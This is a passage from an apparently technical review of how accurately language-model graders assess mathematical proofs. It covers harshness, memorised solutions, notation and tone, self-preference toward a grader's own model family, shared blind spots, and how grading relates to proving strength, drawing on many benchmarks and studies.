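Even so, unfamiliar routes may not be a major cause of harshness in a good grader. Ma and colleagues' best grader, ProofGrader, combines five runs of o3 with both aids and the flexible prompt. It scored 12.2% of proofs more than a point too low and 10.8% more than a point too high. The team read 50 of the proofs that ProofGrader had graded badly. Where it was too harsh, it had typically penalised a false start that the writer later abandoned, counted one flaw twice, or required trivial justifications. They did not list unfamiliar methods among the common causes.

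Gonzalez and colleagues attribute some of the graders' harshness on QEDBench to unfamiliarity. They think DeepSeek-V3 rejects valid proofs because it fails to look beyond standard proof templates, and suggest that Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4 mark down correct pseudocode in algorithms problems for the same reason. Their experts had to give full credit to any complete proof, even one with an unusual approach, so the scores could be used to test this explanation. But it is still a conjecture, because the published error rates do not separate standard from non-standard proofs. The two models' bias in algorithms was also small, at −0.05 and −0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

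Grading systems increasingly build their marking schemes from the reference solution. *RefGrader* does this automatically and has Gemini 2.5 Pro grade in several steps, which improved the model's agreement with human scores on two datasets. If most proofs in the data follow the usual route, overall agreement could improve even if the grader treats unusual proofs more harshly.

### Solutions remembered from training

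The classic proof that the square root of 2 is irrational shows how a remembered solution could mislead a grader:

> Suppose √2 = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so 2 divides a², and hence 2 divides a. Write a = 2c. Then b² = 2c², so 2 divides b as well, which contradicts the choice of lowest terms.

If we change every 2 that is not an exponent to 12 in the famous proof that √2 is irrational, the new conclusion, that √12 is irrational, is true. But the proof no longer works, because 12 can divide a² without dividing a. For example, 12 divides 36 but not 6. With 9 in place of 12, the same argument leads to the false conclusion that √9, which is 3, is irrational. A grader that recognised the famous proof and didn't recheck the divisibility step could pass all three versions.

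Altered problems like these would be a good test of whether graders rely on memory, but existing tests of this kind mostly evaluate models on writing proofs. BrokenArXiv gives models refuted claims to prove. BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark by Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, tests whether models accept a false premise when proving theorems.

Studies of published solutions have the same limitation. Gonzalez and colleagues used a search agent to look for online solutions to the QEDBench problems. It found solutions for 88 and none for 126, and the rest were unclear. The experts' average scores for proofs in the two groups differed by only 0.017 on the 0-to-1 scale. So the availability of a solution hardly helped the writers, but the comparison doesn't measure whether it made the graders more lenient.

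On ProofBench, proof-writing models scored higher on problems from before their training data ended. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 2.73 points on these and 1.72 on later ones, though the later problems may also have been harder. Comparing a grader's score bias on the two groups would test for the same effect in grading.

One result goes against the idea that knowing a solution makes a grader generous. Without any aids, o3 overrated proofs by 1.4 points on problems it had solved badly. On problems it had solved well, it scored proofs 0.9 points lower without the aids than with them. If knowing a solution encouraged undeserved credit, o3 should have been generous on the problems it could solve. The comparison is confounded, because easier problems also get better proofs, which leave less room for overrating.

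Possible memorization also makes the Trojan-Bench results harder to interpret. The 2025 USAMO solutions have been public since that year, so newer graders may have seen them in training and could compare a proof with a known solution even when the reference is withheld. This might be why Gemini 3 Pro graded as generously without the reference as with it, but ordinary leniency would produce the same result.

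### Notation, polish and tone

Gonzalez and colleagues checked whether graders favoured proofs with denser LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas. The correlation was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick, but they found no such link for GPT-5.2 Pro.

These correlations are small, so notation density accounts for less than 3% of the variation in either grader's scores. Assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions and ignoring ties, if two proofs were picked at random, the one with denser notation would get the higher score about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link. With over 1,300 proofs, even such a weak link is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it can explain only a little of Llama's high false acceptance rate. The notation may not be causing the higher scores, because better proofs may contain more formulas.

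Gonzalez and colleagues use the term "sycophancy trap" for a grader that rewards authoritative-looking LaTeX despite broken logic. They cite Llama's false acceptance rate as evidence, but that rate shows only that Llama passed most of the flawed proofs, not that it passed them because of how they looked.

Ma and colleagues looked at the 20 proofs on which o3's scores with and without the aids differed most, by at least four points. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental error. In one proof of a problem from the Putnam, a North American university contest, o3 without the aids called the argument "essentially correct" and gave it 7. With the aids, it identified that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1.

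The 80% figure is hard to interpret, though, without the share among proofs that o3 graded consistently. Models usually write polished proofs, so that share might be nearly as high.

The aids don't always stop a grader from rewarding polish. ProofGrader, which has both aids, sometimes gave high scores to proofs whose lemmas and final steps resembled the marking scheme even though the central claim was false. It also gave too much credit to an elaborate argument by Gemini that never checked a condition the whole method relied on. The proofs with false central claims were both polished and similar to the marking scheme, so it's impossible to say which quality earned the credit.

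Extra length can lower a proof's score. DeepSeek-R1 began one solution with incorrect equations, abandoned them and then gave a valid proof. Human graders judge the final argument in such cases, but ProofGrader also counts the abandoned attempt and can give a score close to zero.

There is even less evidence on tone. Gonzalez and colleagues cite Stephan and colleagues as showing that model judges of mathematics favour an authoritative writing style, and Mahdavi and colleagues as finding that they rely heavily on style rather than mathematical understanding. If a grader favours familiar phrasing, it could also favour proofs from its own model family.

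A controlled test would compare two versions of the same flawed proof, with the same length and notation but different wording, using "clearly" in one and "it seems that" in the other. Both versions would have to keep any admission that a step is unproved. Ma and colleagues instructed their proof writers to say when they could not prove a step, and such a statement shows the grader where the gap is. Replacing it with a confident claim would hide the error as well as change the tone.

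## Whether graders favour proofs from their own model family

A grader shows *self-preference* when it scores proofs from its own model or model family higher than equally good proofs from other models. A model family is a group of models from one developer that usually share training data and methods, such as OpenAI's GPT and o-series models. If graders have this preference, a benchmark with a GPT grader will score GPT's proofs too high, and a model that checks its own work will accept flawed proofs too often.

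### When better proofs look like favouritism

A grader may score proofs from its own model family higher simply because they are better. Suppose a grader marks 100 proofs from its own family and 100 from another, and accepts 95% of valid proofs and 40% of flawed ones, regardless of which family they came from.

| Proof writer | Valid | Flawed | Valid accepted | Flawed accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
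| Own family | 80 | 20 | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Other family | 40 | 60 | 38 | 24 | 62 |

The grader accepts 22 more proofs from its own family, but the gap disappears both among the proofs experts judged valid and among those they judged flawed.

A raw comparison can also hide real favouritism. Suppose the grader's own family is the weaker one, with 40 valid proofs and 60 flawed, and the grader accepts 50% of its own family's flawed proofs but still only 40% of the other's. It then accepts 68 proofs from its own family and 84 from the other. These totals make the grader look biased against its own family, although its acceptance rate for flawed proofs is ten percentage points higher for that family.

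Both distortions occur in real data. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families compare pairs of answers to general chat prompts. Each model judged only other models' answers, some from its own family and some from the other families. Qwen looked heavily biased (+16.0 percentage points) and Yi not at all (−0.4) when each judge's support for its own family was compared with its support for the others. These figures mostly reflected the quality of the answers (correlation 0.95).

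The team then held the answers fixed and varied the judge. With ties counted as half a win, Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons when Qwen judged and 54.4% when the other three families did. Yi's answers won 49.7% when Yi judged and 42.1% when the others did. Both families' win rates were thus 7.6 points higher when their own family judged. All four families' win rates rose this way, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

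In the 2025 USAMO study by Petrov and colleagues, o3-mini greatly inflated the marks for its own solutions, but the same correction shows that nearly all of this inflation was ordinary leniency rather than self-preference. Claude 3.7 gave those solutions only 2.4 points less out of 42. Since o3-mini scored all writers about 1.2 points higher than Claude did on average, self-preference could account for only about half of the 2.4-point difference.

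### Three measures

Gonzalez and colleagues measured self-preference on QEDBench with a regression, which estimates the effect of several factors at once. In simplified form, it is

S = a + bE + dF + u

Here S is the grader's score, a is the grader's general generosity, E is the expert's score and u is an adjustment for the individual proof. F is 1 if the grader and the proof writer are from the same model family, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient d is the extra credit associated with a shared family.

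A second measure looks only at flawed proofs and takes the difference between two false acceptance rates:

D = P(accept | flawed, own) − P(accept | flawed, other)

D is zero in the first example above and ten points in the second. It targets the more serious kind of error, but it assumes that the flaws in both groups are equally easy to see. A strong writer's flawed proofs may contain subtler errors that any grader would miss. Calculating the same difference for an unrelated grader would show whether this is happening.

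The third measure comes from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They point out that a judge may vote for its own wrong answer just because it can't solve the question and so can't tell which answer is right. To allow for this, they take questions that the judge answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly. The judge first compares its own wrong answer with the correct one. It then compares a third model's wrong answer to the same question with the correct one. The measure is

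B = average of [P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for other model's wrong answer)]

Question difficulty affects both how often a model votes for its own wrong answers and how often it votes for other models' wrong answers, so it largely cancels out in the difference between the two rates. On MATH-500, a set of problems with checkable final answers, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time, 20.0 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.2 3B voted for its own wrong answers 30.6% of the time, 5.1 points less often than for other models'.

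B was zero or negative for seven of the eleven judges on MATH-500 and significantly positive for only two, including Qwen2.5-72B, whose result is based on just 20 questions. Across all nine datasets and 37,448 queries, the correction removed an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the original findings stayed statistically significant.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference more simply, as the judge's score for its own answers minus a trusted "gold" judgment. For a grader that scores one proof at a time, this difference is its score bias on its own proofs. A grader that is lenient on all proofs would therefore appear to prefer its own, unless one also subtracts its score bias on other writers' proofs.

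### Small average effects on university proofs

The coefficients below, from Gonzalez and colleagues' regression, are on a scale where a perfect proof scores 1.

| Grader's family | Same-family coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +0.033 | below 0.0001 |
| Claude | −0.002 | 0.65 |
| GPT | −0.009 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek | −0.014 | 0.009 |

Only Gemini's coefficient is positive, and it is small compared with the 0.106 by which Llama 4 Maverick's average score exceeded the experts'. A bonus of 0.033 would not change which model's proofs ranked first, because the experts' averages were 0.91 for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs and 0.84 for those of the runner-up, GPT-5 Pro.

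Gemini was also the only family in which the same model wrote and graded proofs. In the others, GPT-5.2 Pro graded proofs by GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research; Claude Opus 4.5 graded those by Claude Sonnet 4.5; and DeepSeek-V3 graded those by DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The results would fit graders favouring their own proofs but not those of other models in their family, but a single model is weak evidence for that.

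Another possible explanation is that Gemini wrote the best proofs. The regression assumes that every grader's scores rise at the same rate as the expert's. Suppose a discerning grader gives valid proofs 0.95 and flawed ones 0.30, while other graders give 0.95 and 0.50. The discerning grader's average score would be 0.06 lower than the others' on a set of proofs that is 70% valid, but only 0.02 lower on a set that is 90% valid. If its own family wrote the stronger set, the regression would show about 0.04 of self-preference even though there was none. For a grader less discerning than the rest, the error would go in the opposite direction. We can't tell from the published figures whether Gemini is more or less discerning than the other graders.

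The coefficient can also be near zero when a grader is much more lenient towards its own family's flawed proofs, if few of those proofs are flawed. Experts failed only 13.6% of Gemini's proofs. If Gemini accepted its own flawed proofs 20 percentage points more often than other models' flawed proofs, and each extra acceptance raised a score from 0.5 to 0.9, the average score it gave its own proofs would rise by 0.136 × 0.2 × 0.4, or about 0.01. So the regression is only weak evidence that graders catch their own family's errors as often as other errors.

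### Graders are often less accurate on their own proofs

The Open Proof Corpus allows a cleaner comparison, because four models graded their own and each other's olympiad-style proofs. The table shows how often each grader's verdict matched the human label, as reported by Dekoninck and colleagues. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 to 5 points.

| Proof writer | Gemini 2.5 Pro grades | o4-mini grades | o3 grades | Qwen3-235B grades |
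|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **79.4%** | 86.9% | 85.9% | 80.0% |
| o4-mini | 87.1% | **81.3%** | 84.8% | 81.9% |
| o3 | 91.6% | 83.1% | **76.9%** | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.6% | 84.1% | 87.8% | **84.4%** |

Gemini, o4-mini and o3 were each least accurate on their own proofs, but Qwen was most accurate on its own. Accuracy averaged 80.5% when models graded their own proofs (the four figures in bold) and 84.4% when they graded each other's (the other twelve). Each writer and each grader appears once in bold and three times elsewhere, so the 3.9-point difference can't come from some writers being harder to grade or some graders being weaker overall.

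Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes. That is plausible, but a grader also loses accuracy when it rejects its own valid proofs, and the table does not separate the two kinds of error. The human labels might also have been biased towards o4-mini's judgements, because the experts saw lists of possible problems that it had written. The team checked for this and found no significant change in o4-mini's agreement with the experts after the experts began seeing the lists.

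Arkoudas and Batzoglou do report false acceptances separately, though for short proofs in formal logic. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly graded 91% of its own proofs and 89% of o3's, while o3 correctly graded 81% of its own and 92% of Gemini's. On flawed proofs, Gemini's false acceptance rate was 10 percentage points lower for its own work than for o3's (p ≈ 0.65). o3's rate was 33 percentage points higher for its own work than for Gemini's (p ≈ 0.066).

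The comparisons showed no compelling evidence of bias, but the samples were too small to rule it out. If the p-values are two-sided, a normal approximation puts the true difference between −53 and +33 points for Gemini and between −2 and +68 points for o3. The result for o3 agrees with the Open Proof Corpus, where o3 also had the largest drop on its own proofs.

ProofGrader, an o3-based grader built by Ma and colleagues, differed from the expert's score by more than one point on 28.9% of o3's proofs, compared with 23.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 16.9% of DeepSeek-R1's. Ma and colleagues suggest that the grader is somewhat biased towards o3's proofs.

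The figures don't show that o3 was generous to its own proofs, because they count scores that were too low as well as too high. Better proofs are also harder to score, and the experts rated o3's highest, with an average of about 2.9 out of 7, compared with 2.5 for Gemini's and 1.8 for DeepSeek-R1's. When the same grader marked proofs by two much weaker models, most of which were worth zero, its average error fell by half. If a Gemini grader also erred most often on o3's proofs, the difficulty of scoring them would be a more likely cause than self-preference.

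In the April 2026 round of LemmaBench, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each accepted more of its own proofs than of the other's. A difference in proof quality alone would not produce this, but the gaps of 12 and 4 proofs out of 120 could easily be due to chance.

### Self-preference in other tasks

Interest in the subject grew after Panickssery, Bowman and Feng published *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* in 2024. According to Roytburg and colleagues, the paper found a correlation between models' ability to recognise their own news summaries and their preference for them. Early studies like this often compared a judge's votes for its own answers with its votes for others' answers, without checking which answer was better.

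Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with their baseline, using GPT-5.2 to supply the correct labels. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo voted for their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for another model's. The two sets of summaries may not have been equally poor, because each only had to be worse than the reference. Even so, the original experiment is no longer strong evidence that these models favour themselves.

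Other studies do find favouritism after controlling for answer quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) used a regression and found that the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than quality alone would explain. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families. Older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than quality alone would explain.

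*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reports that larger models often had more of the bias that remained after the correction. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, B rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. Asking judges to reason before voting reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others.

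*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, found some self-preference in every model it tested. The evidence that models favour others in their family was weaker. Among Qwen-based models, nine of the twelve scores measuring preference for a related model were positive. If each score were equally likely to be positive or negative, nine or more would be positive about 7% of the time.

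These effects can matter when models have similar scores. The 6.7-point average lift that Awuni and colleagues found is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a ranking of chat models. But those judges had to choose between two acceptable answers, often based on taste. A proof grader with a marking scheme has less freedom, which may be why the average effects on QEDBench are smaller.

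### Recognition or familiarity

One explanation for self-preference is self-recognition, in which the judge detects that it wrote an answer and favours it for that reason. Another is familiarity, in which judges may favour text to which they assign a higher probability, whoever wrote it. A model's own output tends to be probable because the model uses those same probabilities to generate it.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested how model names affect judges' rankings of medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when the names were hidden. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, ranked them higher than the other judges did. Hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. A judge might still recognise its own style without a name, so this result is stronger evidence against names as the cause than against recognition.

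Awuni and colleagues measured how familiar an answer was to a judge by the probability the judge assigned to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its first 400 characters. Judges assigned each token about twice the probability when the answer came from a model in their own family. When the team added this familiarity to its regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. General similarity of meaning and style did not predict the judges' choices.

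These judges never saw their own answers, so recognising their own text can't fully explain the preference. But the 61% doesn't prove that familiarity causes it. Models from the same family may agree about what a good answer contains, which would make each other's answers both more predictable and more appealing. A stronger test would reword answers to make them less predictable without changing their content.

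Familiarity could affect the grading of proofs in much the same way as a preference for certain notation or tone. The effect may be weaker, though, because standard mathematical phrasing leaves less room for a model family's own style.

### Errors that a family both makes and misses

A grader that doesn't favour its own model family may still miss the errors its family makes. For example, a model that accepts the false inference about prime factors in the divisibility proof will use it in its own proofs and mark it correct in anyone's. This is a *shared blind spot*, an error that the same model or related models make when writing proofs and miss when grading them.

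Blind spots can look exactly like favouritism in the figures. Suppose a grader misses 80% of one kind of flaw, its blind spot, and 20% of all other flaws, whoever wrote the proof. The blind spot accounts for half of its own family's flawed proofs but only a fifth of another family's. Its false acceptance rates are then

- own family: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%
- other family: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%

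D is 18 points, even though the grader treats every flaw the same regardless of which model wrote the proof. The regression's same-family coefficient would also rise, because the expert's score measures how serious a flaw is, not whether this grader can detect it.

Roytburg and colleagues' baseline has the same limitation. A judge that reached a wrong answer through a misconception will probably accept that answer when grading it, while another model's wrong answer may rest on a different mistake. So the 20 points for Qwen2.5-72B could reflect a repeated misconception rather than self-preference. Using only cases where both models gave the same wrong answer would remove much of this problem.

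The pattern in the Open Proof Corpus fits blind spots somewhat better than favouritism. A grader that favours its own proofs should accept more of both the valid and the flawed ones, and accepting more valid proofs raises its accuracy. In a set with 36% valid proofs, like the corpus's test set, accepting both kinds 14 percentage points more often would lower accuracy by 0.64 × 14 − 0.36 × 14, or 3.9 points. A blind spot affects only flawed proofs, so accepting those about 6 points more often would lower accuracy by the same amount. This argument is weaker for a grader that already accepts nearly all valid proofs, because it has little room to accept more.

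Models often reject their own faulty inferences when they see them in isolation, so not every mistake is a blind spot. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of several models searching for proofs together, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly claimed to have solved a research problem. A Gemini grader rejected the proof and identified fatal flaws in its central argument. This case shows that a grader can catch its own family's errors, but one case can't show how often that happens.

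### Telling favouritism from blind spots

Several experiments would give different results under the two explanations.

| Experiment | If the grader favours its family | If it shares a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Change the author's name on a flawed proof | The score may change | The score stays the same |
| Reword the proof but keep the mathematics | The extra credit shrinks | The grader still misses the flaw |
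| Put the same flaw in another family's proof | The grader catches it more often | The grader misses it as often |
| Compare equally good valid proofs | Its own family's score higher | Neither family scores higher |

Changing the name attached to a proof tests only for favouritism that depends on the name. A grader that responds only to familiar wording would give the same score under any name, so the experiment also needs the rewording test. The rewording must leave the flaw intact, because a language model asked to paraphrase a proof could easily supply a missing step, and the grader would then be right to accept the new version.

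The most direct test for favouritism is to put the same flaw into proofs by different model families, so that only the surrounding text differs. Experts would need to confirm that the flaw is equally serious in each proof. Researchers could also ask the grader to solve the problem itself several times. If it keeps making the error it missed when grading, a blind spot is a more likely explanation than favouritism.

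QEDBench's existing scores could show whether a grader rejects a smaller share of valid proofs from its own model family than from others, so this comparison needs no new experiment. Favouritism should lower that share, but the difference would be detectable only if the grader rejects enough valid proofs.

### Hiding the author and changing the grader

Hiding the author's name is easy, but it can remove only the part of self-preference that depends on the name. The main studies of proofs had already hidden the name. The QEDBench prompt presented every proof as a "student solution", so Gemini's coefficient of +0.033 can't come from seeing its own name. Ma and colleagues' prompt attributed every proof to "another language model", including the o3 proofs that o3 misgraded.

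Rewording proofs in a neutral style also disguises the author's writing habits, but it does not correct a grader's blind spot, because the flawed mathematics is still there.

A grader from another family can address both problems. On o3's proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, replacing o3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader raised accuracy from 76.9% to 91.6%. On Qwen's proofs, however, Gemini was less accurate than Qwen itself, at 80.6% against 84.4%. A grader's accuracy on the kind of proof in question matters at least as much as its independence from the model that wrote the proof.

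Graders from different families also miss some of the same errors, perhaps because they learned from many of the same texts. Suppose three graders from different families each accept 30% of flawed proofs, and a proof passes only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, 0.3³, or 2.7%, of flawed proofs pass. Now suppose instead that all three always accept the same 20% of flawed proofs. To keep its overall rate at 30%, each grader must accept 12.5% of the rest. Even if their errors on the rest are independent, about 20% of all flawed proofs pass.

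A technical error can also make a mixed panel look more independent than it is. In the *Viva La Vida* case, the graders came from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families. Gemini and GPT rejected the proof on its merits, but the request to Claude failed, and the system recorded the failure as a rejection. The stored result was identical to a unanimous verdict from three families, although only two had judged the proof.

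## What stronger models improve

Models that write better proofs tend to reject more flawed proofs when grading, which fits the idea that graders miss the errors they would make themselves. But many of these models also reject more valid proofs, and at least one excellent proof writer is a very lenient grader, so the best proof writer available is not necessarily the best grader.

### Do better proof writers grade better?

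To compare proving with grading, Kong and colleagues had each of eleven models try to prove 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying examinations and grade 91 existing proofs of those problems. GPT-5.5 counts as two of the eleven because it was tested at two reasoning settings. In the table, a rejection earns less credit if its reasons match the experts' poorly, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the two grading columns.

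| Model | Own proofs correct | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected (with credit for reasons) | Overall grading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 62.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.5-high | 59.7% | 52.6% | 59.5% | 55.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8% | 96.5% | 47.2% | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7% | 68.5% | 63.0% | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.1% | 60.9% | 56.5% | 58.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 99.5% | 41.4% | 58.5 |
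| GLM-5.2 | 36.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% | 68.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 34.4% | 80.4% | 49.6% | 61.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.8% | 92.4% | 44.5% | 60.1 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 21.8% | 96.1% | 33.7% | 49.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7% | 95.9% | 32.5% | 48.5 |

The study summarises each relationship with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two measures and ignores the size of the gaps between them. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the correlation is

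ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Models' ranks at writing proofs are closely related to their ranks at rejecting flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, ranks third at writing proofs and seventh at rejecting flawed ones, so the squared difference between its ranks is 16. The squared differences for all eleven models add up to 47.5, which gives a Spearman correlation of 1 − 285/1320, or 0.784. Proof-writing rank has a correlation of −0.492 with accepting valid proofs and only 0.214 with the overall grading score.

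Eleven models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. A standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.33 to 0.94 for rejecting flawed proofs, −0.85 to 0.17 for accepting valid ones, and −0.46 to 0.73 for the overall score. Only the first excludes zero. The true uncertainty is larger because the approximation treats the models as independent, although several come from the same developer. Each accuracy is also based on few proofs, since the percentages imply that 46 of the 91 were valid and 45 were flawed.

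The overall correlation is especially unstable. Removing the two weakest proof writers, Intern-S2 and gpt-oss-120b, changes it from 0.21 to −0.44, but lowers the correlation with rejecting flawed proofs only to 0.60. Using the arithmetic mean of the two grading columns instead of the harmonic mean changes the overall correlation to −0.16. On these problems, choosing the best proof writer would not have been a reliable way to find a good all-round grader.

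Kong and colleagues suggest that detecting critical errors draws on the same ability as constructing rigorous proofs. Another possible explanation is that some graders are stricter and so reject more proofs, both flawed and valid. This matches the pattern in the table, where GPT-5.5-xhigh scores 17 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on flawed proofs but its acceptance rate for valid proofs is 43 points lower.

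Opus is also the clearest example of a model that writes proofs well but often misses errors when grading. It proved 59.0% of the 200 undergraduate problems in the same study, second only to GPT-5.5-xhigh's 64.5%. Yet as a grader on the full VerifierBench, it accepted about 62% of the flawed proofs. gpt-oss-120b accepted 61% of them, though it proved only 20.5% of the undergraduate problems. The two models also accepted nearly the same share of valid proofs, so their acceptance rates barely reflect the large difference in their proving ability. Opus did give better reasons for its rejections.

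Comparisons between finished models can't show whether learning to solve problems improves grading, because the models differ in many other ways. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in a small experiment by training one model, Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, only to reach correct final answers. Its accuracy on final-answer test problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its accuracy at labelling every step of a proof correctly hardly changed, from 48.2% to 48.3%. It became slightly worse on all four other grading tests.

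The experiment used one small model and rewarded answers rather than proofs, so training in proof writing might carry over better to grading. But it does show that not every gain in mathematical skill makes a model a better grader.

A model's skill on a particular problem may affect its grading more than its general skill does. In the ProofBench study, o3 overrated proofs most on the problems it had solved badly, though the proofs for those problems were also weaker. A model that writes strong proofs on average could still grade poorly on problems it can't solve.

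### Two graders, error by error

Kong and colleagues also sorted the mistakes in VerifierBench made by a weak proof writer, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, and by the strongest one, GPT-5.5-xhigh, so the two models' errors can be compared.

| Grading error | Intern-S2 | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs passed | 251 | 112 | −55% |
| – with reasoning errors | 152 | 74 | −51% |
| – with structural errors | 59 | 25 | −58% |
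| – with the wrong objective or a misread problem | 34 | 11 | −68% |
| – with unsupported assumptions | 5 | 1 | – |
| – with other errors | 1 | 1 | – |
| Valid proofs rejected | 17 | 95 | +459% |

The stronger grader misses at most half as many flaws in every sizeable category, though the improvement seems to be larger in some categories than in others. Missed incomplete arguments fall from 45 to 14, while missed unjustified leaps fall from about 100 to just over 50. Leaps therefore make up a slightly larger share of its misses, but with samples of this size, the difference in shares could easily be due to chance.

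GPT-5.5-xhigh passes 139 fewer flawed proofs but rejects 78 more valid ones, so its total wrong verdicts fall only from 268 to 207. This is a large improvement for someone who wants to keep errors out of a collection of proofs, but it could make grading worse for a teacher marking mostly correct work.

A calculation from signal detection theory helps separate strictness from *discernment*, the ability to tell valid proofs from flawed ones. Suppose a grader assigns each proof an internal plausibility score and passes it if the score exceeds a cut-off. Suppose also that the scores of valid proofs and those of flawed proofs follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

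d′ = z(share of valid proofs accepted) − z(share of flawed proofs accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Raising the cut-off lowers both shares but leaves d′ unchanged.

Intern-S2 accepts 95.2% of valid proofs and 61.3% of flawed ones, while GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts 78.9% and 26.7%. Both have a d′ of about 1.4. Under these assumptions, if Intern-S2's cut-off rose until it accepted only 78.9% of valid proofs, it would accept about 28% of flawed ones, nearly matching GPT-5.5-xhigh. Ten of the eleven graders have a d′ between 1.2 and 1.5, and GPT-5.2 has a d′ of 0.8. Most of the variation between graders on this test is therefore consistent with different cut-offs.

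The bell curves are an assumption, and the team's selection of proofs on which Intern-S2 wavered could distort the comparison in either direction.

Comparing two models also can't show how strength affects grading in general. GPT-5.5-xhigh and Intern-S2 come from different developers and differ in size and training. Claude Opus 4.8 writes much better proofs than Intern-S2 but shows no comparable drop in false acceptances. The table shows that one strong model misses fewer flaws of every common kind than one weaker model, while applying a much harsher standard.

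### Small graders without a reference solution

On olympiad proofs, stronger graders seem better at telling correct proofs from flawed ones, as well as stricter. Naik and colleagues compared two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models (GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B). The models graded expert-labelled proofs from three collections, without a reference solution or marking scheme. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

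The smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. On average, their false acceptance rate differed from the frontier models' by 13.3 percentage points, and their false rejection rate by only 1.1. Balanced accuracy weights the two rates equally, so false acceptances account for over 90% of the differences in balanced accuracy. The frontier models caught more flaws without rejecting many more valid proofs, so a higher cut-off for accepting proofs can't alone explain their advantage.

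The best rates of accepting flawed proofs are also far lower on olympiad proofs than on VerifierBench. On the 1,000 proofs of IMO-GradingBench, one of the three collections, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort accepted 5% of flawed proofs. GPT-5.2 accepted 35% on VerifierBench, but the prompt, pass line and selection of proofs also differed.

Frontier models also graded more consistently. Naik and colleagues gave each grader the same proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. The least consistent frontier configuration beat the most consistent small model by about 7.6 percentage points, and the largest gap was about 25 points. Part of a small model's apparent weakness is therefore inconsistency, and specialised prompts can recover much of the lost accuracy.

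However, a model's size only roughly predicts how well it grades. *FaithSieve* tested six models as direct judges on 350 olympiad problems and 200 university problems, with one GPT-4o proof per problem. The first-error columns count a rejection as correct only if the grader also names the first faulty step.

| Grader | Olympiad, pass/fail | Olympiad, first error | University, pass/fail | University, first error |
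|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 71.7% | 77.0% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.1% | 48.0% | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.6% | 57.7% | 75.5% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.0% | 53.7% | 76.5% | 61.0% |

A ranking of graders on competition problems may not hold for a university course. Opus 4.6 has the best pass/fail accuracy on olympiad proofs, but on university proofs it beats the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model by only one proof out of 200. DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes last on one of the two proof sets and second on the other.

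The stronger models have a clearer advantage at finding the error than at judging whether a proof is correct. On olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4 leads the small Qwen model by 12 points when only the verdict counts and by 19 when the grader must also locate the first error. On university proofs, the leads are 10.5 and 14 points. Counting only verdicts may therefore understate what a stronger model adds, especially if a writer will use the grader's comments to repair the proof.

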